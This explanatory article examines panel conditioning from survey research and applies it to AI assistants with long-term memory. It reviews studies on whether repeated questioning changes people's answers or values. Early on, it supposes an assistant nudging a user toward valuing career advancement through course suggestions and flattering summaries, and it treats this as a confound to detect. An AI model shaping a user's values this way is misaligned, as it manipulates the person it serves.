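# Panel conditioning and long-term AI assistants: telling real changes in a user's values from changes caused by measurement

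## What panel conditioning is, and why a long-term assistant faces it

Panel conditioning is any effect that earlier interviews have on a person's later answers, attitudes or behaviour. Survey researchers encounter it when they interview the same people repeatedly over months or years. An AI assistant with a long memory similarly questions one person over time. It builds a *user model*, a stored estimate of what that user values, and revises it after new answers and conversations. Some of this information comes from *elicitation*, which means asking the user, directly or through ratings and choices, to learn what they value. If elicitation alters people, or alters how they answer, then it causes some of what the assistant records as change in the user.

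Suppose an assistant asks a user every month how much career advancement matters to her, on a scale from 1 to 7. She answers 4 in January and 6 in July. She may care more about advancement because her firm created a senior post in the spring that she wants. Answering the same question for six months may have made her think more about her career and want more from it. She may want the same things as in January, but have noticed that a 6 brings useful job leads while a 4 brings follow-up questions. She may have answered in January after a bad week and in July after a good appraisal. Or the assistant may have talked her into wanting advancement by spending the spring suggesting courses and calling her ambitious in its summaries. The recorded answers would be the same in every case. Planning her weeks around promotion would serve her well if the senior post explains the rise, but not if her January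 answer only reflected a bad week.

### Panel surveys and Lazarsfeld's question

A panel survey interviews the same people at two or more dates, and each round of questions is a *wave*. Other surveys, such as election tracking polls, draw a new sample each time, so they can show that a population has changed but not which people changed. Hillygus and Snell (2015), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, give the example of undecided voters. Ordinary polls find that roughly 5 per cent of the electorate is undecided at any point in a campaign, while panels show that these are not always the same people. Panels also show the order of events, which is necessary but not sufficient for a causal claim.

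Researchers have worried about panel conditioning for nearly as long as they have used panels. The encyclopedia entry *Panel Studies* traces the first systematic account of the panel method to Lazarsfeld and Fiske in 1938. In 1940 a seven-wave study followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the presidential campaign. That same year Lazarsfeld, in *"Panel" Studies*, wrote that the method's big unsolved problem was "whether repeated interviews are likely, in themselves, to influence a respondent's opinions" (quoted in Hillygus and Snell). According to Struminskaya and Bosnjak's *Panel Conditioning*, he already distinguished issues that concern a respondent before any interview from other issues. Our user had probably thought about career advancement before the assistant brought it up, but a question about the treatment of farm animals might have been her first occasion to think about it.

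Warren and Halpern-Manners (2012) write in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* that social scientists usually assume the answer to Lazarsfeld's question is no. They warn that if this assumption is wrong, researchers can misjudge whether people changed, how much, and what the change is correlated with. Hillygus and Snell repeat a joke by Warren Miller, a pioneer of the American National Election Study, that its panel was an expensive way of getting people to vote, but they report clear effects in many panels, little or none in others, and no good account of when to expect them.

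Researchers look for conditioning by comparing people of different *tenure*, the number of rounds of measurement they have already gone through. They usually compare long-standing participants with a *refreshment sample*, newly recruited people who answer the same questions on the same date. *Attrition*, the loss of participants over time, distorts this comparison whenever the people who leave differ from those who stay. The election study's 2008–2009 panel lost 36 per cent of its respondents in less than a year of monthly interviews, and people who care about a survey's topic tend to stay. Long-standing members of a political panel can therefore seem more interested in politics than newcomers, even if nobody in the panel has changed.

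### What could lie behind the rise from 4 to 6

*Outside change* is a lasting change in the user's values caused by something other than the assistant, such as the senior post, or a bereavement that lowers her rating. *Induced change* is also a lasting change in her values, but one caused by being asked, as when the monthly question turns a mild interest into an ambition that would survive if the questions stopped. *Reporting change* is a change in how she answers while her values stay the same. The user who gives a 6 to get job leads does this on purpose, but it can also be unintentional. She might read the scale differently after six months, or answer more frankly because she has come to trust the assistant.

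*Passing variation* is change in answers that does not last, including the effects of mood, inattention and random error. The bad week in January is an example. The *reliability* of a question is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences rather than passing variation. *Assistant influence* is change that comes from the assistant's advice, summaries or actions rather than its questions. The courses it suggested and the word "ambitious" in its summaries are examples. In practice, assistant influence is hard to distinguish from induced change, because a question such as "Have you thought of applying for the senior post?" both asks and advises.

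Induced change and reporting change together make up *measurement-induced drift*. Survey researchers have their own names for the pair. Yan and Eckman (2012), in *Panel Conditioning*, write "conditioned change in true status" for induced change and "conditioned reporting" for reporting change. Their example of conditioned reporting is the respondent who learns to deny recent household purchases, because a yes brings a string of further questions. They treat each answer as a true value plus an error, and the same bookkeeping works for one user. Let V stand for how much she values advancement, placed on the seven-point scale, and e for the gap between that value and the answer she gives. Then

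6 − 4 = (V in July − V in January) + (e in July − e in January)

Outside change, induced change and, usually, assistant influence affect the first bracket, while reporting change and passing variation affect the second. The two brackets can also partly cancel. For example, a real rise of 3 points combined with a 1-point drop from her using the scale less generously would give the same record.

A change in her values is still genuine if measurement caused it. She really does want advancement more than she did, and she might well stand by the wish after hearing where it came from. So a builder has to find out both whether her values have changed and whether the asking changed them, without treating evidence of the asking's influence as evidence that the change isn't real. No statistic can settle what the assistant should then do about it.

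Yan and Eckman could fill in both brackets because they could check survey answers against administrative records. Their respondents reported whether their household received a German unemployment benefit, and the records showed who had actually received it. Without such records, they argue, nobody can assign a change in answers to one bracket or the other. No comparable records exist for values, such as how much people care about their careers.

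### How assistants measure a user in 2026

Assistants of this kind are now ordinary consumer products. *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026) describes an autumn wave of them, with Meta's Muse still at the top of the App Store six weeks after its launch. It adds that most people have no idea yet what to do with them.

Some assistants ask users directly about their preferences. A screenshot in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) shows the assistant asking whether the user prefers family-friendly hotels, one-of-a-kind experiences or affordable options when travelling, with a note that the answer helps shape what appears tomorrow. Survey interviewers seldom tell respondents what each answer will get them. The note is honest and useful, but it also gives the user a reason to choose the answer that will bring the best results rather than the most accurate one. OpenAI has since retired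 Pulse in favour of scheduled tasks, as announced in its help page *ChatGPT Pulse* (June 2026). Other ChatGPT features also ask direct questions. When OpenAI launched shopping research in November 2025, it described a tool that asks clarifying questions and combines the replies with what ChatGPT remembers about the user.

Ratings and choices take less effort. Pulse let users give each item a thumbs up or thumbs down, and OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* describes the same buttons for products. That page also acknowledges that a remembered dislike can be applied too broadly. For example, a user who once said they dislike clowns may see no clown costumes for their dog, even though they might have been open to one.

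Assistants now do most of their measuring without asking the user anything. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes a background process that reads across many conversations and keeps an up-to-date description of the user, who doesn't have to ask it to remember anything. It uses implicit preferences as well as stated ones, so "I live near San Francisco" becomes a reason to suggest local options. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves individual topics while the user chats. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that Anthropic's coding tool also takes notes on users' preferences and feedback.

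With the user's permission, Google's Gemini draws on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search as well as the conversation. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Hundreds of photos from a golf course may lead the system to infer that a father loves golf, when he is there because he loves his son, who plays it.

The assistant saves the results in a memory that the user can partly inspect. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps as possible sources. Users can read and correct a summary, but both the summary and the list of sources under a reply may be incomplete. Claude's memory by default excludes health, religious beliefs, politics and similar subjects, which a survey of values would ask about. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in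 it*, from August 2026, announced a shared memory for chat and Cowork, the product that carries out tasks, so a remark in conversation can affect a document written weeks later.

None of this documentation describes a seven-point scale for values, so a deployed product would more likely record our user's rise from 4 to 6 as a change in text, from "interested in promotion" to "focused on reaching a senior post". Text makes the problem harder because there is no agreed distance between the two phrases.

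Stored estimates also fail when they stay the same after the user changes. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, lists Gemini's known faults, including missing a divorce or a death in the family, crediting a relative's tastes to the user, and suggesting a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak. A builder who worries only about false changes will overlook these faults. When the system misses a real change, the record looks the same as it would if the user's preferences were stable.

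### Where the comparison with surveys holds and where it fails

Panel respondents and users of a long-term assistant both remember what they said last time, tire of repetition and notice what their answers lead to. In both settings, someone compares two records and treats the difference as a change in the person. Assistants also lose users, as panels lose respondents. Users who feel misread are presumably more likely to quit, and if so, the ones who stay make the user model look more accurate than it is.

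But many of the survey researcher's methods depend on having many people, and an assistant follows one. It cannot observe how the same user would have changed over the same six months without it. *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (2026) gives the relation s = t − e + 1, where s is tenure, t is the current date and e is the date of entry, all counted in waves. A survey that recruits at several dates can compare people of different tenure on the same day. For a single user, e never changes, so each month that passes also adds a month of measurement, and her own record cannot be used to separate the effects of the two. The company could compare across its users, but that would give an average effect, and the assistant has to decide what happened in her particular case.

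Panel researchers also try to keep the questionnaire the same. Hillygus and Snell cite the maxim that the "way to measure change is not to change the measure". An assistant has no fixed questionnaire and chooses each question based on earlier answers. A user who rates career highly will probably be asked more about her career, so the values she already rates highly are the most exposed to any effects of asking.

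The measuring instrument, which here is the assistant's memory system, also changes. OpenAI describes three successive designs of ChatGPT's memory between 2024 and 2026, and Anthropic moved users from an older memory system to a new one in 2026. An update like these can change a user's record even if the user hasn't changed or answered any questions. This is not one of the five causes above, and a builder should rule it out first. That is easy if each entry is labeled with the version of the software that wrote it.

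When a program reads a user's mail instead of asking her questions, she doesn't have to form a view or put it into words. This removes the usual cause of panel conditioning, at least until she opens the memory summary and reads a description of herself. The risk instead is that the program misinterprets her data, as with the golf photos.

The largest difference between an assistant and a survey institute is that the assistant acts on its estimate. If it starts sending job leads because of a user's answer, the user will have been reading them by the time they answer again. Contact is also more frequent. Hillygus and Snell cite research suggesting that conditioning is more common when interviews are a month or less apart, and many people talk to their assistant every day.

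No published study appears to have measured panel conditioning in the users of an AI assistant. The nearest work measures something else:

- *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found in two experiments that sharing emotions with an AI made people likelier to choose an AI over a human the next time. It followed these with a month of daily use, run with OpenAI, which varied what people talked about. That is a test of assistant influence, since it did not vary how often anyone asked them about their preferences.
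- *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) put its participants through ten interactions and then asked whether the assistant had adapted to them and whether they trusted it. It did not ask whether they had changed themselves.
- Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, cover 99 sessions over four months, with simulated users. Each simulated user's preferences stay fixed except at five scripted events, so no amount of asking can move them. The assumption that Warren and Halpern-Manners questioned is part of the software.
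- *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) interviewed people about AI in museums every year from 2023 to 2026. It concedes that the interviews may have led them to pay more attention to AI and to rehearse a story of personal change. This is a caveat about people talking to a human interviewer, and the study had no way to size the effect.

Applying survey findings to assistants is therefore an argument by analogy. The analogy is strongest when an assistant openly asks the same person the same question every month, as with the career rating. It is weakest for preferences that software infers from photos and receipts, because nobody asked the user anything.

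## Which answers shift when people are asked again

Most answers barely change when people are asked again. When researchers compare people who have answered a question before with people who have not, the two groups usually differ by no more than a few percentage points, and often by no more than chance would produce. The exceptions form a rough pattern, and some involve questions that a personal assistant would want to ask.

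### One earlier interview, two years before

The General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes, questioned a new sample in every round until 2006, when it began reinterviewing the same people every two years. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) uses this change to compare how people who had taken part in 2006 and people taking part for the first time answered the same questions in 2008. An earlier version of the analysis, in Halpern-Manners's 2013 dissertation, covers 297 questions, 1,536 returning respondents and 1,581 new ones. People who agree to a second interview may differ from people who don't, so Halpern-Manners included newcomers only if they came back for a second interview in 2010.

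The groups differed on 35 of the 297 questions at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about 15 such differences. At the 1 per cent level they differed on 21, and chance would produce about 3. Halpern-Manners then applied a correction that limits the expected share of flukes among the differences found to 10 per cent. That left 18 questions, or 6 per cent of the total, of which perhaps two are flukes.

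Several of the clearest differences were in what people were willing to disclose. Among newcomers, 7.9 per cent refused to give information about their phone, compared with 1.2 per cent of returning respondents. For income, the refusal rates were 6.1 and 4.3 per cent. Returning respondents were also more likely to say they were divorced or widowed (25.9 against 21.6 per cent). This seems to be a change in reporting, since being interviewed is unlikely to affect whether people are divorced or widowed.

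A few attitudes differed too. Returning respondents were more likely to call public assistance for Black Americans about right (53.5 against 43.6 per cent), to say that people have a right to make hateful speeches in public (67.1 against 60.8 per cent), and to call sex before marriage always or almost always wrong (34.9 against 30.8 per cent). These results are the closest to our user's career rating, and the ten-point gap on public assistance is not trivial after a single interview two years earlier. But Halpern-Manners found no difference on other socially charged questions, and found no rule that would have predicted which answers would differ.

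As a check, Halpern-Manners compared the groups on 19 questions that were new to everybody in 2008. Their answers differed at the 5 per cent level on one question, about what chance predicts, so the differences elsewhere probably come from the earlier interview. A few of the new questions were sensitive, for example about sexual advances at work. If one interview had made people more forthcoming in general, the returning group should have answered those differently too, but it did not.

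### Knowledge and "don't know"

Returning respondents also did better on four science questions, about whether antibiotics kill viruses (65.6 against 59.4 per cent correct), the source of radioactivity, the movement of continents and the relative size of electrons and atoms. None of these gaps is individually significant after the correction, but all four are in the same direction.

*Relating Question Type to Panel Conditioning* (Toepoel, Das and van Soest, 2009) found a clearer version of the pattern in the Netherlands. The researchers put nine questions of different types to 981 experienced panel members and 2,809 members of a new panel. The two groups' answers differed only on knowledge questions about less familiar subjects. Questions about attitudes, actual behaviour and facts showed no effect. Nine questions are too few to show that attitudes in general are unaffected, especially given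 the American results.

Many questions about values depend on what the user knows, even though an assistant has little reason to quiz its user on science. Someone who has never checked what their pension fund buys can't say much about whether they mind it holding shares in arms makers, and being asked may prompt them to check.

Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel (2013), in *Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions*, studied questions of about this difficulty. They found that novices answered "don't know" significantly more often than experienced respondents, but found no systematic difference in the preferences of those who gave an answer. If our user says in January that she has no view on taking a pay cut for a shorter week, and in July that she would take one, a program comparing the two entries would report a new value. But she may only have become more ready to work out an answer.

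Neither result holds everywhere. Bilgen and Dutwin (2023), in *The risk of panel conditioning can be managed in a properly curated panel*, report that tenure made no significant difference to political knowledge and hardly any difference to "don't know" answers on AmeriSpeak, the panel that their employer, NORC, runs. One of their questions was which party had the most members in the US Senate, which people can learn from the news without a survey.

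Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023), in *Panel Conditioning in A Probability-based Longitudinal study*, likewise found no difference in "don't know" answers between three groups of German panel members with different amounts of survey experience. But the most experienced members were 6.0 percentage points more likely than the least experienced to speed through the questionnaire. They were no more likely to choose answers that avoid follow-up questions, as in Yan and Eckman's example of household purchases. Halpern-Manners found little sign of this in the American data either. These findings are mildly reassuring about the user who avoids a 4 because it brings more questions, but they don't apply to the user who gives a 6 to get job leads, since surveys offer nothing comparable.

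### Asking nine times as often

In most of these comparisons, the experienced respondents are people who chose to stay in a panel. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning how much people are questioned, and the best one took place in Germany in spring 2020. The German Internet Panel surveyed its members every two months on politics, society and the economy. When the pandemic began, its researchers randomly divided 6,397 members into eight groups. They invited seven groups (5,598 people) to an additional ten-minute survey every week for 16 weeks and left the eighth (799 people) on the usual schedule. About two thirds of each weekly questionnaire repeated earlier questions with at most slight adjustments, so the weekly survey resembled an assistant's regular check-ins more closely than most panels do.

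*Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency* (Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, 2023) compared the groups' answers to the regular two-monthly survey during the 16 weeks and for more than a year afterwards. The researchers tested 86 questions, some at several dates, for a total of 112 tests. They adjusted for demographic differences and, to reduce the risk of chance findings, used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of tests.

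| Questions in the regular survey | Tests | Differences before correction | Expected by chance | Differences after correction and adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention COVID-19 | 22 | 8 | about 1 | 4 |
| Repeated from the weekly surveys, without mentioning COVID-19 | 29 | 6 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Unrelated to the weekly surveys | 61 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The five surviving differences vary in direction. People who had taken the weekly surveys felt less personally threatened by COVID-19 (0.81 lower on an 11-point scale) and thought themselves less likely to catch it (0.31 lower on a 7-point scale). But they were more concerned about it in general (0.22 higher on a 4-point scale) and more in favour of giving Germany's federal states greater powers in a pandemic (0.47 higher on an 11-point scale). They also reported feeling less depressed (0.18 lower on a 4-point scale).

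Each of these shifts is between 5 and 8 per cent of its scale's full range. Our user's rise from 4 to 6 is a third of her scale's range. If asking about careers changed people's answers no more than asking about the pandemic did, the average effect would explain only a small part of her rise.

Cornesse and colleagues expected the differences to appear during the weekly surveys or just after them and then fade, but none of the five appeared then. Four appeared within six months of the last weekly survey, and the one about state powers appeared more than a year after it. A question that weighed the economic damage of pandemic measures against their benefits showed a gap of about the same size all three times the panel asked it, but that gap was not statistically significant after the correction. Of the 18 questions that the panel asked more than once, 15 never showed a difference.

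The experiment has limits that matter for an assistant. Even the newest members had already received ten invitations to regular surveys, and the longest-standing 46, so it measured the effect of asking experienced respondents more often. A first question might have had a larger effect, although the newest recruits showed no stronger effects than the others. The comparison group had only 799 people, so even if everybody answered, a difference had to reach roughly an eighth of a standard deviation to remain significant after the correction. The main analysis also departed from the random groups by counting people as treated only if they took part in at least one weekly survey, though these participants matched the comparison group on age, gender, education and several other characteristics.

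Everyone also filled in the surveys alone, online. Cornesse and colleagues suspect that discussing a subject with an interviewer would keep it more in people's minds. An assistant that discusses a user's career may be more like an interviewer than a web form.

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran a related experiment on its own panel, whose members take about two surveys a month. *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (Amaya, Hatley and Lau, 2021) reports that all members answered a survey about news in November 2019. The researchers then randomly chose 1,000 members to get no more questions about news until the following August, and invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys on the subject. In August both groups answered again, along with new recruits.

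Pew's staff had picked the questions whose answers they thought most likely to shift, and they worried that repeated questions would make people follow politics more. Instead, 50 per cent of the people Pew had questioned often said they followed government and current affairs most of the time, against 57 per cent of the people it had left alone. Reports of frequently discussing politics were lower even among existing members who had received few questions about news, at 18 per cent against 24 per cent of new recruits.

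Amaya and colleagues think the lower figures are more accurate, because people stop exaggerating how civic-minded they are once they trust the pollster. They allow that tiredness or haste could also lower the figures, and they had no record of people's news reading to check the answers against. Under either explanation, an assistant with the same data would wrongly record that a user had lost interest in politics.

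Pew also compared members recruited in different years. In August 2020, 60 per cent of the newest recruits said they followed government most of the time, compared with 51 per cent of those recruited in 2018 and 2019 and 55 per cent of those recruited in 2014. The 2014 recruits were not the lowest, which does not fit a steady decline with each extra year of surveys. Identification with a political party did not differ significantly in any of 20 comparisons between recruitment years. Reported voter registration was the exception in this analysis. It was a few points lower among the newest recruits, and the difference may reflect a real effect on behaviour.

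### Sensitive matters

Survey researchers have long suspected that repeated questioning is most likely to change answers about personal subjects such as drinking, debts and marriage, which users also discuss with AI assistants. In *Conditioning Effects in Panel Studies*, Burgard, Bosnjak and Wedderhoff (2020) statistically combined the results of existing studies in a meta-analysis. They screened 2,355 articles and kept 19 reports that compared experienced and new respondents at the same date. These reports yielded 154 effects, 116 on behaviour and 38 on attitudes.

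The researchers expected experience with surveys to make people more candid about their attitudes and less candid about their behaviour. On average, they found neither effect. Every pooled estimate was very small, and none was statistically significant.

That average includes studies with medium to strong effects in opposite directions. Cornesse and colleagues describe two. In a 2014 experiment, Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche found that asking people repeatedly about drunk driving and minor theft made them more likely to report these behaviors. In 2012, Torche and co-workers found that adolescents who had already answered questions about alcohol, cigarettes and drugs were less likely to report using them.

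Refusals are just as hard to predict. Returning respondents in the General Social Survey refused the income question less often than newcomers. But in the German panel that Kraemer and colleagues studied, the most experienced members were more likely to refuse sensitive questions.

*Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes* (Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas, 2024) followed members of an Australian panel through four waves of a survey on social cohesion. Across 13 questions prone to self-flattering answers, such answers increased slightly, by an amount that varied with age, personality and neighbourhood. This contradicts the usual theory that people become franker as they get used to a survey. Because the study tracked the same people from wave to wave, changes in Australian life could also have affected their answers.

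A builder can't correct for panel conditioning by adjusting every sensitive answer by a standard amount, because nobody knows whether to adjust up or down. If a user first mentions heavy drinking in month six, she may be drinking more, or she may now trust the assistant enough to admit it.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement between studies is probably noise. Before correcting for multiple testing, Cornesse and colleagues found 21 differences, including in trust in the European Parliament and in snacking, and could have invented an explanation for any of them. They suspect that multiple testing explains part of the disagreement in the literature, and that journals' reluctance to print null results has kept other studies like theirs from being published.

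Conditioning effects also tend to appear more often when survey waves are closer together. In the 2014 experiment on drunk driving and theft, effects appeared when the two surveys were a month apart but not when they were a year apart. Burgard and colleagues found the same tendency across their collection, a little more strongly for attitudes than for behaviour. However, Torche and co-workers found effects after a year, and the General Social Survey differences appeared after two.

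Memory may be part of the reason. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, found that some members of a German panel remembered their answers from an earlier wave, but judged the resulting error to be low once four months or more had passed. The effects are likely to be largest when an assistant asks every month or every day.

At the extreme, researchers ask the same question twice within one survey. *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* (2025) discusses a 2021 finding by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston that asking before and after an experimental treatment did not bias the estimate of the treatment's effect. However, if the first question shifts answers equally in the treated and untreated groups, the shift cancels out of the estimate but would still be present in a single user's record.

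The number of earlier interviews seems to matter less than the interval. Burgard and colleagues found no effect of the number, but about half of their comparisons involved people with only one earlier interview, so the test was weak.

It is plausible that answers shift more when people have weaker prior opinions, but the support is only indirect. Lazarsfeld already suspected that issues new to the respondent were different. The Dutch effects arose only on unfamiliar subjects, and party identification, which most people settle early, did not change in Pew's data. The German effects were mostly on COVID-19, about which nobody had a long-held opinion in March 2020. But COVID-19 was also the subject of the weekly surveys, so the experiment can't separate the effects of novelty and repetition. The American results fit the explanation less well, because they include attitudes to race and premarital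 sex, on which people had probably already made up their minds.

Some reported conditioning is really attrition, as when people who find politics dull drop out of a political panel. Cornesse and colleagues cite two observational studies, one finding that attitudes strengthen over a panel's life and the other that members become "politicized". Neither study can show that the interviews caused the change.

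The problem remains when a panel has no fresh sample for comparison. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, about an Austrian election panel, had none, so its researchers related answer quality to the number of waves each person had completed, which ran up to 23. But someone who completes 23 waves was presumably more conscientious than average to begin with. *Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025) also addresses whether changes in panel data are real or come from the interviewing.

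### The case that the problem is small

There is a good case for not worrying about panel conditioning. The German experiment surveyed people nine times as often and found five robust differences in 112 tests. Pew looked for conditioning where its staff most expected it and, apart from voter registration, found no sign that its surveys were making people more political. The meta-analysis concentrated on sensitive questions because researchers expected larger effects there, but the average effects were close to zero. If journals do favour positive results, the true effects are even smaller than the published ones.

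Bilgen and Dutwin go further, saying that conditioning in panels serving many clients is "not a major, nor even minor, concern". They surveyed AmeriSpeak members twice, almost a year apart, on subjects such as immigration, climate change and gun control, and found that opinions had become neither more extreme nor more moderate. NORC and Pew have a stake in the quality of their own panels, as did the Australian authors, who still published an unwelcome result.

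This nearly settles the matter for a pollster, who can tolerate a two-point shift in a national estimate and can reduce it by using a panel with several cohorts. The argument is weaker for an assistant, which may ask about the same few values for years, while most panels change the subject from one survey to the next. Bilgen and Dutwin themselves say that any minor effects are likely to arise with repeated measures, and the German effects were concentrated on the repeated subject.

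Pollsters also need only the average to be right. Suppose a monthly career question raised half of all users' ratings by one point and lowered the other half's by one. The average would stay the same even though every user's rating had changed. The AmeriSpeak check is evidence against large hidden changes of this kind, but it involved only one repetition, after nearly a year. Pennay and colleagues examined how consistently individuals answered 33 questions over four waves, and found that people were almost as likely to become less consistent as more consistent. Conditioning may affect people differently, or the variation may be temporary.

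### Risk by kind of question

The ratings below are judgements of how likely asking alone is to change a user's later answers enough to mislead an assistant. A low rating does not mean the answers will be stable, because temporary variation affects all of them. The examples are invented, and "evidence" means evidence from surveys.

| Kind of question | Example | Risk | What the rating rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
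| Plain facts | Do you have children? | Low | Evidence. Toepoel and colleagues found no effect; a few household facts did differ in the General Social Survey. |
| Everyday tastes | Do you prefer a window seat? | Low | Extrapolation. Binswanger and colleagues found no systematic shift in preferences, but studied harder questions. |
| Firmly held values | How important is your religion to you? | Low | Mostly extrapolation, from the stability of party identification at Pew. Some American attitudes on race and sex are counterexamples. |
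| Familiar values, asked about often | How much does career advancement matter to you this month? | Low to medium | Extrapolation from the weekly German surveys, where the repeated subject was also a new one. |
| Weakly held values | How much does the treatment of farm animals matter to you? | Medium | Evidence that "don't know" can give way to an answer with practice. Extrapolation that the answer itself will move. |
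| Sensitive matters | How much do you drink? | Medium, in either direction | Evidence. Burgard and colleagues found an average near zero, with sizeable effects both ways in single studies. |
| Knowledge of unfamiliar subjects | Do you know what your pension fund invests in? | High | Evidence from the Dutch comparison, with weaker support from the General Social Survey. AmeriSpeak showed no effect on political knowledge. |

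## How being asked changes people and their answers

Survey researchers and psychologists have proposed several mechanisms behind induced change and reporting change. A builder who knows them can work out which ones a particular assistant is likely to trigger. The evidence for them is uneven. Official records show that interviews alter some kinds of behaviour, but the best-known theory of how interviews alter opinions has done less well in tests.

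### Thinking further about a question

People often have no ready answer to a survey question, so they put one together from whatever comes to mind. Sturgis, Allum and Brunton-Smith argued in 2009 that the question then works as a "cognitive stimulus". After the interview, respondents may think the issue through, discuss it with friends and family, or follow it more closely in the news. By the next wave they have a considered opinion to report. Our user's values would show induced change if she had given promotion little thought before the assistant asked, then mentioned the question to her sister, looked up what senior staff earn, and found by February that she wanted the job.

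A more detailed version of the theory uses a model from cognitive psychology in which memory is a network that links subjects, such as promotion, to other subjects and to good or bad feelings. A question about promotion activates that subject and whatever is closely linked to it. Each activation makes the person's opinion easier to recall, until it is stored and they no longer need to work it out. Feelings that agree with the stored opinion come to mind more easily than feelings that conflict with it, so the person gradually discounts the conflicting ones and the opinion becomes more consistent. The opinion also becomes more extreme as the agreeing feelings gain weight.

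Suppose our user likes the pay of a senior job but dreads the hours, and leans slightly towards wanting it. Each month, when she is asked about it, she thinks of the pay a little more readily than the hours. Her rating could rise from 4 to 6 this way even if she learned nothing new about the job.

The model predicts that weakly held views will move most, because opinions that already come to mind quickly and are consistent and extreme have little room to change. For the same reason, most of the movement should come between the first and second interviews. Researchers tested the first prediction with the German Longitudinal Election Study, which interviewed the same voters six times before the 2009 federal election. They compared these voters with fresh samples, weighting for demographics and political interest. The share of people who didn't know how they would vote fell considerably more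 among the repeatedly interviewed voters than in the general population. It fell less among those who had named a party quickly at the start or had held extreme views of the parties. However, weighting can't remove unmeasured differences between the groups, and an election forces people to decide by a fixed date, while few questions about values have a deadline.

The German experiment with weekly surveys can't test the prediction about the first two interviews, because all its members were already experienced.

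Laboratory work supports parts of the theory. Downing, Judd and Brauer (*Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, 1992) asked 150 students about 15 political issues, such as offshore drilling and the minimum wage. Each student gave an opinion up to six times on some issues and never on others. The last opinion was always on a 29-point scale. Half the students gave their earlier opinions on nine-point scales, and the other half chose between two words, such as "good" and "bad". A computer then timed how quickly they judged each issue good or bad.

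Students answered faster on issues they had already given opinions on, but only by about an eighth of a second after six repetitions. Their ratings became more extreme with repetition if they had been choosing between two words, but not if they had been using the nine-point scale. Downing and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that people who have circled a number remember roughly where it was and circle it again. The difference between the formats was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08), so it is uncertain whether using a scale keeps ratings from becoming more extreme.

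In a second experiment, Downing and colleagues found that views also became more extreme when people expressed them aloud in their own words. A user's conversation with an assistant about her career is closer to this experiment than to a survey with a rating scale. If the laboratory result carries over, the conversation could push her views further than the monthly rating does. However, the students in the first experiment gave all their answers in one sitting, so that experiment doesn't show whether such a shift lasts for months.

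Real panels have given the theory weaker support. *Panel conditioning and scale reliability* used the British Household Panel Study to examine whether merely asking people political questions makes their beliefs look more coherent. Sturgis and co-workers later found some support for this in the same panel. But Das, Toepoel and van Soest (2007), in *Can I Use a Panel?*, point out that this later analysis had to ignore attrition and general trends over time. Their own analysis of a Dutch panel allowed for attrition and found conditioning only in knowledge questions. The theory can explain this case most easily, since a person who couldn't answer a question has something definite to look up.

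Pennay and colleagues tested the theory on 1,333 Australians who answered the same questions in four annual surveys. If people had been thinking the issues through, their answers to related questions should have come to agree more closely. That happened for two of five pairs of questions, while two pairs showed no change and answers to the fifth came to agree less. People's answers should also have become more consistent from year to year, but on individual questions only five changes were statistically significant, and three of those were decreases.

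The Australian survey was a mild stimulus because its waves were a year apart and members of such panels usually don't know that a question will be repeated. A user whose assistant asks about her career on the first of every month knows that it will ask again, so she has more reason to think about her answer in between.

If answers change because being asked makes people think further about a topic, "don't know" answers should become rarer, and the remaining answers should become quicker, more consistent and more extreme. Most of this change should happen early. An assistant is most likely to cause it by asking a first question about something the user has hardly considered, such as the treatment of farm animals, especially if a conversation follows.

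### Questions that change what people do

Asking people about an action makes them more likely, or occasionally less likely, to take it, which psychologists call the *question-behaviour effect*. The best evidence that questions change behaviour as well as answers comes from cases where researchers can observe the behaviour without asking about it.

Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein found in 1993 that people were more likely to buy a car or a computer after being asked whether they intended to. The effect was stronger among people with no experience of the product. Greenwald and colleagues found in 1987 that asking people to predict whether they would register and vote raised both registration and turnout, but Smith, Gerber and Orlich found no effect when they repeated the voting experiment in 2003.

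Zwane and colleagues showed in 2011 that household surveys can have similar effects in poorer countries. People who had taken part in a health survey used more water treatment products and bought more health insurance. Two other experiments, on small loans, found no effect on borrowing.

Being asked about a behavior can also lead people to do less of what the questioner might consider prudent. Crossley and colleagues compared the administrative wealth records of Dutch panel members and found that a set of questions about saving for retirement reduced later saving, on average. Some respondents may have concluded that they already had enough, but the records can't show why they saved less.

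*Participating in a panel survey changes respondents' labour market behaviour* (Bach and Eckman, 2019) provides the most convincing evidence from a panel. Bach and Eckman studied a German survey that asked people on unemployment benefit every year about government programmes, such as training in how to apply for jobs. The survey institute had picked its sample at random from an official register. Bach and Eckman drew a second random sample of the same size, 38,350 people, from those the institute had not picked. They used official records, not interviews, to find out who in either group had joined a programme.

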